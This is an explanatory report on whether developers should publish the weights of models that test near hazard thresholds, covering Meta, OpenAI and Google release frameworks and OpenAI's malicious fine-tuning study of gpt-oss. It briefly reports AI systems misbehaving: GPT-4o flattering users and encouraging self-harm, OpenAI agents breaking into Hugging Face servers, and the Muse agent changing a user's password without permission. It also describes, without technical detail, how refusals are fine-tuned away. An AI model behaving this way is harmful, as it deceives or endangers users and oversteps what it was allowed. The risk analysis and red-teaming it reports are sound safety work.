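# Deciding whether to release the weights of a trained AI model that tests close to a hazard threshold

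## Why the decision comes late, and why published weights cannot be recalled

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call these models open source, though most releases leave out the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

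Publishing weights has advantages. Researchers can study a model's internals, which a chat window does not expose, and an organisation with sensitive records can run the model without sending those records to anyone. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Open weights can also help defenders against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on closed models had blocked the reverse engineering it needed.

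People who want help with a pathogen or a computer intrusion can download the same weights. Developers of advanced models therefore test for dangerous abilities, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, and many set a hazard threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy requires extra safeguards or forbids release. They care about uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. The decision is awkward when a developer has planned to publish, has nearly finished training, and finds that its release candidate (the trained model it is considering for release) scores close to the threshold.

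### Hosted access and published weights

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it. With hosted access, users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), and the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights there. Once the weights are published, users can run the model wherever they like, and the developer sees none of the computing.

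Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune it on support tickets, but an attacker might train it to stop refusing requests or to get better at something the developer hoped it would do badly. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they hold the training data while the job runs and can refuse the job.

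### From training data to release candidate

The developer first gathers trillions of words and word fragments of text and discards some of it, which is its first chance to leave out material on subjects such as dangerous viruses. The model then learns to predict the text during pretraining, which is long and expensive. Shorter rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, called post-training, then teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, work through problems at length and use tools such as a web browser. Finally, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release its weights. It explains its tests and reasons in a preparedness report, which companies often publish as a "system card" or "model card".

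Developers test for dangerous abilities near the end of development because the tests need a nearly finished model. A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably carry out tasks, so a low score at that stage is weak evidence. Post-training can also change a model's abilities a lot. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 case in which OpenAI post-trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters on human demonstrations and ratings. The small model beat the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three language benchmarks, although post-training used only about 0.3 per cent as much computing as pretraining. Post-training brought no gain on many other benchmarks, so a developer would have had trouble predicting which abilities would jump.

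Models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and nobody has a dependable way to remove it afterwards. The best time to keep a dangerous subject out of a model is therefore before pretraining begins, when the developer knows least about how capable the model will be. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that if filtering the training data doesn't work as intended, the failure may show only at the end of the run, and the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

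Developers can test partly trained versions earlier, and Tse and colleagues want them to estimate, before training, the gap in dangerous abilities between the model with its safeguards intact and a copy with them stripped out. This gap widens as models grow. But early results go out of date, and the same framework calls for new tests after any material change to the training data, the post-training methods, the model's tools or the manner of release. Many of those changes happen during post-training, so the decisive results arrive after the company has spent the money and often after it has promised a launch. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model shortly before the planned release date to run more safety tests.

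Even the last test result is uncertain. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training, and a test team could always have tried harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence, results vary so much with the prompts and examples used that testers struggle to show with high confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A result of "probably below the threshold, but not by much" is therefore normal.

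### What publication takes away

A developer can manage a hosted model that tests close to a hazard threshold by using safeguards, which are measures that reduce misuse. Input and output filters block dangerous exchanges, and staff monitor traffic for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development"; it banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running a downloaded model, Anthropic would not have seen their activity. A developer can release filters with published weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

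A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models whose weights OpenAI published that August. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had a similar flaw, OpenAI could only have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch.

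After release, the only safeguards left are those built into the weights, and most of these can be removed. The usual one is refusal training. Lermen and colleagues undid it in Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing, according to the survey of such results in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Attackers can prompt the model to write the harmful examples they need for fine-tuning instead of collecting them. Methods designed to resist such tampering have done somewhat better. Their inventors often report that a model withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack, however, the best resistance Casper and colleagues know of lasts only around several hundred steps (a step is one update to the weights). They add that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens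 of dollars. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model with its refusals removed.

Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data holds up better, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that a model never acquired. But a user can still give the filtered model a textbook or scientific paper, and the model can answer from that.

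Defenders of open weights rightly reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Users often jailbreak hosted models, and researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through its own fine-tuning API. But the developer of a closed model can at least fix the vulnerability. Defenders also argue that retraining the largest open models takes so much hardware and skill that only well-funded groups could do it. Tse and colleagues accept this for direct modification, but note that one professional team can strip the safeguards and repost the result for ordinary users to download.

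### Abilities that arrive after release

Distance from the threshold matters more for open weights partly because publication makes the model available to every kind of user at once, and the developer cannot choose among them. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of tested ability than a hosted one. They recommend setting that level by an overall judgement of the users, the setting, the model's abilities and society's defences, which leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

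A released model can also become more capable over time. Its weights stay fixed, but the prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods around them keep improving, and each improvement works on every copy already downloaded. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to quantify such improvements with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It compares *C*, the amount of computing used to train a model, with *C′*, the estimated amount that training would have needed to reach the score the model gets with a later technique, but without using that technique. The gain is *C′/C*, so a gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as a training run five times as large would have.

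Most of the surveyed techniques scored above 5 and many above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the original training. One technique, from 2021, used a second model to grade 100 candidate answers to a maths problem and submit the one it rated highest. With that grader, a model of 6 billion parameters outscored one of 175 billion that had taken an estimated 26 times as much computing to train. Training the grader took about 0.05 per cent as much computing as pretraining. But each answer took about 200 times as much computing to produce, which would be a much bigger problem for a company serving millions of customers than for a person with one question.

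These figures are rough estimates of past gains. Davidson and colleagues based them on published results rather than running their own experiments, and the researchers who published those results had reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique did well. A large gain in maths implies little about the gain in biology. Developers have also built many of the older techniques into current models, so the multiples from 2023 are a poor guide to how much outsiders could improve a model published in 2026.

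The mechanism still operates, however. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, score higher on hard science questions when users let them compute for longer, so their effective ability can rise after release with no change to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on the output of a stronger one, has worked with as few as 1,000 examples. The output of any stronger model that comes out later could therefore be used to improve an open model already in circulation.

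Davidson and colleagues concluded that a developer should treat its measurements as a lower bound and keep a safety buffer, acting before the model reaches the level it fears. They thought the buffer could be thinner where the developer monitors how people use the model and can step in, which is possible only with hosted models. Ability is not really a single number, but it can be treated as one here, with *c* the level measured on release day, *g* whatever others later manage to add and *T* the threshold. The developer of a hosted model could check *c + g* against *T* every few months and tighten access when the sum got close. A developer that publishes the weights cannot tighten access later, so before release it has to guess the largest value *g* will ever take.

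A release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, can also fall over time as organisations patch their systems and rival models catch up. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes weights, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes, and that the developer may then open it. That is a good reason to expect some caution to be temporary, but it does not help a developer that has already published the weights and finds that attackers improved faster than defenders.

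### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 shows how little time a recall allows. A Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia published this family of three language models on GitHub and Hugging Face in April 2024, and Microsoft deleted them within hours. The launch notice still visible on Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page is dated Monday 15 April, but The Information, excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, put the launch on Tuesday.

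The team apologised on X on 16 April, in a post that Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. It wrote that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. It promised to run the missing test quickly and then publish again, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM 2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and tested whether it could, for example, produce violent or disturbing content. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft declined to comment and that several people had meanwhile downloaded the files and put them back on the same two sites.

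The reposted copy's model card lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits redistribution, so the people who reposted the files could argue that they had the right to. In July 2026, more than two years after the deletion, that copy of the largest model showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The missed check concerned offensive content, not weapons, and the models were below the best closed systems of their day, so the episode is not evidence of danger. But it shows that a few hours were enough to put the weights beyond recall, even for a modest model that no one was trying especially hard to preserve.

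### The five outcomes

A developer whose candidate model tests close to a threshold has five options. It can release the weights as planned if it judges the margin sufficient. It can delay the release to run more tests or give defenders time to prepare. It can cancel the release. It can keep the weights closed and offer the model only through its own products or API, a closed-release fallback. Or it can alter the model, for instance by removing some of its dangerous knowledge, and publish the altered version.

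Developers can combine these options. In a staged release, they widen access in steps, each depending on what they learned from the previous one. Z.AI says it gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to a broader public and through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that has published its weights can no longer choose any of the other four options, while one that has delayed or kept its weights closed can still publish later.

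## What developers' own rules require when a trained model crosses a threshold

Most large developers have published rules about what they will do when a model tests as dangerous. Many of these rules go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Z.AI (then called Zhipu), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise is voluntary, and each company picks its own thresholds. The rules of Meta, OpenAI and Google matter most here, since all three keep some models closed and publish the weights of others.

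### Meta's rules of February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, when its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models from an American company. A copy of version 1.1 in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, has the same date, and Meta's later change log lists no separate revision. There is no sign that the thresholds changed between the first version and version 1.1.

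Meta (2025) first listed six disasters it wanted to prevent, three involving cyberattack or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons, such as the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill. For each one it described threat scenarios, or ways someone might use a model to cause the disaster. It then rated a model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario.

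Meta rated a model "moderate" if it gave no significant uplift, and could release it. A model was "high" if it gave significant uplift but did not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario. Meta would not release such a model, would limit access to a core research team, and would try to bring the risk down to moderate. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned form of release, in which case Meta would stop development.

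Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model, which set a very high bar. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month. Read literally, the definition covers neither model, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other.

Meta's framework also gave it a way to lift the stop. If a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and repeat the assessment, which could lower the model's rating to "high". This is arguably reasonable, since an attack succeeds only if every step does. But it also let Meta change the threshold after a model had crossed it.

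Meta's framework also limited which models it covered. Its scope paragraph included models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while its glossary included only those that exceed them. Open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed systems, so under either wording an open-weight model could fall outside the framework however much help it gave with a pathogen.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

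Meta replaced these rules on 7 April 2026 with version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It ends with a change log that lists the main differences. Meta applied this version when it released the hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and it does not appear to have published a later one by mid-October 2026.

| Clause | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones | Models likely to beat Meta's own or the most advanced models in a risk area; models at least equal to one that Meta already judged dangerous without safeguards; any model that took 10^26 or more operations to train |
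| Test for "high" | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Response to "high" | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only with safeguards that bring the risk to moderate or lower |
| Test for "critical" | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
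| Response to "critical" | Stop development | Develop only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; release only with safeguards that bring the risk to moderate or lower |
| Risk areas | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI systems |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta has loosened its rules most clearly for models rated "critical". It no longer promises to stop development, or to pause it while it investigates. The change is smaller in practice than in wording, because development would still halt for a while. In the explanation under its table, Meta concedes that the security measures for a critical model are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", since a development team needs to work with the weights. It commits to resume only after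 it has finished its risk assessments and validated its safeguards, but it now describes the halt as a condition to satisfy.

The revision loosens the rules for models rated "high" less than its wording suggests. The 2025 rules already required Meta to bring a high model down to moderate, and Meta could release a moderate model. The default has changed from keeping the weights internal unless Meta reduces the risk to going ahead with the launch once it has. Both rules can lead to the same decision, but a team with a launch date will probably argue a borderline case differently under each.

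Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" tightens its rules mainly for models that could be dangerous while still in development, for instance if someone stole the weights. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in the outcome, which is a much easier condition to meet than uniquely enabling it. The change log presents the new phrase as the replacement in deciding whether a model is high or critical, but the 2025 test for "high" used "significant uplift", and it is hard to tell whether a material factor is more or less than that. The part of the critical test that deals with release still uses "uniquely enable".

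Meta tightened the rules more clearly in the less prominent clauses. The wider definition of a covered model includes a candidate that trails the frontier if it matches a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Meta made such a finding in July 2026. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the model "high" before mitigations and "moderate or lower" after them. Any later open-weight candidate that equals it in the same risk area therefore falls under the framework, whatever OpenAI or Anthropic has released.

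Meta also changed what it compares a model against. In 2025, a disaster belonged on its list only if nobody could cause it with "existing tools and resources", which by then included other companies' AI models. The 2026 text adds "but without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can no longer drop a scenario from the list because a rival's model already makes it possible. However, the glossary still describes an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A new model could show almost no uplift in such a study and still be a material factor compared with a world without AI. The framework does not settle which comparison would prevail when a release depends on it.

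Meta's 2025 cyberattack scenario involved a model that could break into a fully patched network with the best available protection. In the 2026 scenario, the network needs only the security typical of its kind, so a less capable model can meet that part of the test, but the break-in must now result in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

### The working numbers

In 2025 Meta's framework gave no figures, and Meta said that the science of evaluation could not yet support them. Version 2 of the framework has a few, and they show how Meta would handle a late test result.

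For cyberattack, Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a single machine or solve a self-contained puzzle to find a hidden string of text. It measures pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model stays under 75 per cent in every category of challenge, without hints, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and need not test further. Reaching 75 per cent in any one category leads to harder tests. (One clause of the escalation procedure has this backwards and sends models that score below the threshold to the harder tests, but the surrounding clauses make the intention plain.)

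A model can reach the 75 per cent trigger while failing about seven of every eight attempts. If it solves a challenge with probability *p* on each attempt, then pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 0.75 when *p* is about 0.13. A trigger this low suits a first screen, because an attacker with a downloaded model can try as often as they like, and missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary second test.

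While the harder tests are running, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" for the planned form of release and does not release it in that form. The burden of proof therefore shifts as soon as the model passes the easy tests, and a developer with a launch date would have to wait even if everyone in the company expected a clean result.

The harder tests use whole networks with standard defences, and real, large code bases. Meta's examples of a "high" result are a model that completes at least one corporate-scale network attack from start to finish, in ten attempts, without setting off any alerts, and a model that produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Meta describes the standard as "reliable and consistent success", but its examples, read strictly, set a lower threshold, because one success in ten attempts on one network would meet the first.

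Meta's published figures for biology concern safeguards. Its example is BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that measures whether a model refuses questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. For a model above "moderate or lower", Meta would accept safeguards if the model refused or answered safely at least 80 per cent of the time in ordinary use, and at least 40 per cent of the time under every attack in "a typical adversarial attack portfolio". A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to six in ten questions under the most successful attack. Meta says it may raise the figures for riskier models or forms of release. It also promises to describe the attacks and results in its preparedness reports, so outsiders should be able to see which figures it used.

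### Why an open-weight candidate faces a harder test at Meta

Meta assesses cyber risk separately for each form of release. If it will host a model, it tests the model with added software and tools that help it perform. If it may publish the weights, it also trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that outsiders could get out of it. Meta calls this domain-specific capability training and promises to do the same for models with a fine-tuning API. The 2025 rules required Meta only to account for the tools an attacker might add.

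The same model can therefore be rated "moderate or lower" as a hosted product and "high" as a download. Falling back to a closed release needs no special decision under these rules, because the model has already passed for that form of release. Meta must also update its preparedness report if moving a model from closed to open release materially changes its earlier assessment.

It is much less clear what happens to a candidate model that rates "high" for release as a download. Meta must show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and it commits to testing them against the attackers that each form of release would allow. For open weights, these include people who can train the model further and so cheaply remove its refusals. If Meta counts fine-tuning as an attack, refusals would not be enough for an open-weight model that is "high" in biology to pass. The model could pass only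 if it lacked the ability in the first place or if Meta found a way to remove it permanently.

Meta has not stated this conclusion. Its BioTIER example lets it decide which attacks are "typical". If it tested only clever prompts, an open-weight model could pass even though someone could remove its refusals within hours. The passage on attackers points to a stricter reading, in which the tests must also include attempts to remove the refusals, and only that reading would make the safeguards useful after publication. But a company under pressure to launch could use the same document to defend testing only prompts.

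If a model reaches the cyber threshold, Meta promises to study whether the model's cyber ability favours attackers or defenders, and to consider giving access first to defenders, such as large software providers and widely used open-source projects.

### Who signs off at Meta

Under version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating before mitigations. Under one section, either of them may then ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve release, but another section makes every deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. This inconsistency probably makes little difference, because the director reports to that officer.

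Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the development of its models, so the person who has to accept a delay is the one whose team built the model. Naming him is still an improvement on the anonymous "leadership team" of 2025, because outsiders now know whom to hold responsible. Meta also added protection for employees who report breaches of the framework, though their reports go to the same two officials and an internal governance team. The board of directors oversees compliance generally but has no stated role in a particular release.

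In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He wrote that Meta was "implementing" a structure in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He recommended similar structures to other companies.

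The proposal would give directors, who do not build the models, a role between testing and launch, but its wording makes it unclear whether they could block a release. They would approve the criteria but only "review" whether a release met them, possibly after the weights were public. Zuckerberg also acknowledges in the essay that Meta is founder-controlled, and a founder who controls the votes can replace directors who disagree with him.

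It is unclear whether Meta has carried out the plan, and the essay gives no date. In September, Wang called for independent oversight of every lab's launch criteria, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*, but he was arguing about the industry, not announcing a change at Meta. On 15 October, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced Meta's largest open-weight release since the essay. Whether the directors reviewed it first does not appear to be public.

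A later newspaper report suggests that Zuckerberg was making release decisions at the time of the essay. The Indian Express's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* relies on three unnamed people who knew about an August meeting on Muse, an agent that operates apps for its users. By their account, Wang and a colleague knew of safety problems, including a test in which the agent changed a user's password without permission, and Zuckerberg said it was ready to release. Meta disputes that pressure from a competitor drove him, and points out that it had already delayed the product for several months. Muse is a hosted product, so its risks differ from those of released weights, and Meta could fix it after launch. The account is still some evidence that release decisions are not always made at the formal sign-off.

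### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governed the release of gpt-oss four months later, sets two levels of capability. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches Critical if it could create new routes to such harm.

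In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic technical training in the field, in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline serves the same purpose as Meta's exclusion of general-purpose AI but is more precise, because it stays fixed when other companies release better models. Critical means that the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

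OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Under the framework, publishing a model's weights can make an earlier assessment out of date, so a favourable assessment of the hosted model is not enough to approve releasing its weights. Many of OpenAI's listed safeguards, such as monitoring usage and restricting access to trusted users, depend on hosting. As at Meta, no clause forbids open weights, but a High rating nearly rules them out.

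OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and need not follow the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Meta's 2026 framework does not give its directors this power over individual decisions. With open weights, the power is of limited use unless the directors exercise it before publication.

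The framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

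The clause leaves the thresholds unchanged but alters what OpenAI must do when a model is High. For an open-weight candidate, the last condition is the hardest to meet. If a rival has published a High model with only refusal training, OpenAI could not satisfy the condition by publishing its own with the same protection. It would need a safeguard that persists in the weights, such as the removal of dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI did not have to apply the clause to gpt-oss because it concluded that the model stayed below High even after hostile fine-tuning.

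Supporters of such a clause can say that a company achieves little by withholding what anyone can already download. But companies could cite one another to justify weaker and weaker safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to remain the more protective party is meant to prevent this, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Whether comparison with released models is a sound basis for a decision is a separate question that depends on how one measures the comparison.

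### Google and its Gemma models

Google sells access to its Gemini models and publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack. For each level, it recommends how strongly to protect the weights against theft. For misuse, it requires a documented argument that the safeguards are adequate, and a governance body must accept that argument.

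If Google follows its own recommendations for protecting weights from theft, it can publish a Gemma model only while that model is below every critical level, because anyone can download published weights. This is an inference from the recommendations. Google has described its practice with Gemma differently, as testing in proportion to a model's ability. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said the model's better results in science and mathematics had prompted specific tests of whether it could help someone make harmful substances. The tests indicated a low level of risk, and Google published the weights.

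Google also ties its rules to other companies' behaviour. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it argued that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google reserved this right in general terms, whereas OpenAI has to point to a particular release and meet listed conditions before it relaxes anything.

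### Laws and governments

A company can rewrite its own framework, as Meta did, so outside constraints matter. Meta's 2025 framework opened by citing the Seoul commitments. The scope paragraph of its 2026 framework no longer mentions them, although Meta kept a rule that matches in substance the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose risk the company cannot control.

The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, but TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that this exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's framework. The developer must then evaluate the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic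 risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

None of these duties forbids a company from publishing weights. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights that power is useful only before release. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law. Meta is still bound by the law and must show compliance another way.

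The United States relies on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026, the Trump administration was implementing an executive order that included a voluntary 30-day review of new models, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. Zuckerberg objected that 30 days was a long time at the current pace of development. He proposed instead that companies give the government partly trained versions of their models, so that officials could begin securing critical systems before training ended. For an open-weight model, this would give defenders a head start before attackers could download anything.

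In the same month, the administration reportedly told developers that it would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests. A Reuters article, published by The Straits Times as *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. If they are right, the government tests models before release if the company could still withdraw them afterward, but does not test open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn. An American developer with an open-weight candidate near a threshold would then have to decide without an official test result or an official body to share the decision with.

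In September Meta, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

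## Testing what others could make the model do: worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Meta and OpenAI both treat publishing a model's weights differently from hosting it, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Many modified versions will soon exist, and the developer's release-day tests cover only the original. The developer therefore needs to estimate how dangerous the worst modified version could be. The most direct way is to train a copy of the release candidate to be as harmful as possible, test it against the hazard threshold and keep it private.

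Developers of open models used to rely on other evidence, such as uplift studies with volunteers, which Meta ran before it published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In its study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, others also had the model, and Meta found no significant uplift. A study like this measures what people manage to do, which a written test can only indicate indirectly. But the volunteers used a model that nobody had trained for the task, and a determined attacker might well train it first.

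*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to the refusal tests that accompanied earlier open releases. A refusal rate describes the model the developer shipped and gives little idea of what an attacker could turn it into. The five researchers, all at OpenAI, tested this directly on gpt-oss before its release, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI published their study on 5 August 2025, the same day as the weights.

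### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. The researchers tested the larger, more capable one. They considered an attacker who only removes the model's refusals, as hobbyists routinely do, and one who also trains it in a dangerous subject. A company could also make a model more dangerous by accident when fine-tuning it for ordinary biology research.

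The imagined attacker has technical skill and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The attacker can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's internal training system, which produced its reasoning models and which no outsider has.

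A seven-figure budget is generous for an attacker, since it could roughly match what OpenAI spent on computing for the final training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to a little over $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If an attacker with that budget could not train a comparable model from scratch, the obstacle would mostly be expertise and data.

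OpenAI's framework tracks three areas of risk, and the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for two of them, biology and cyberattack. They left out the third, AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), because gpt-oss was not close to the High level there and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks.

### Training for biology

The researchers first trained away the model's refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and could keep its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They report results for this version separately, which is useful because it is the version an attacker with modest means could most easily produce.

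Next they trained the model for biology. It practised with a web browser because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing considerably raises scores on biology tests. The training data combined public sets of biology and chemistry questions, in-house specialist material and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its report-writing product. Early experiments had shown that the model trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had o3, a stronger hosted model that OpenAI had released in April 2025, insert errors into published protocols, then trained gpt-oss to spot them. They note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of this data, so using it pushes their estimate of the danger from novices upwards.

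They then ran four main tests:

- The long-form questions ask for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and a language model marks the answers against a rubric.
- The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice. It covers know-how that is hard to find in print, such as what someone learns only by trying a procedure.
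- ProtocolQA describes 108 published laboratory protocols with a serious error in each and the failed result, and asks for the fix. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates.
- TroubleshootingBench, which was new, works the same way but uses 52 protocols that experts had carried out themselves and that nobody can find online.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The o3 version stood in for what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

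The table also includes the cyber tests, described below. It combines results from the study, which used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and the model card, which used the final version, so small differences in rank are not reliable.

| Test | Expert score | Released gpt-oss | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | Open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | 0%, because it refused | Above the experts | Above fine-tuned gpt-oss | Level with fine-tuned gpt-oss |
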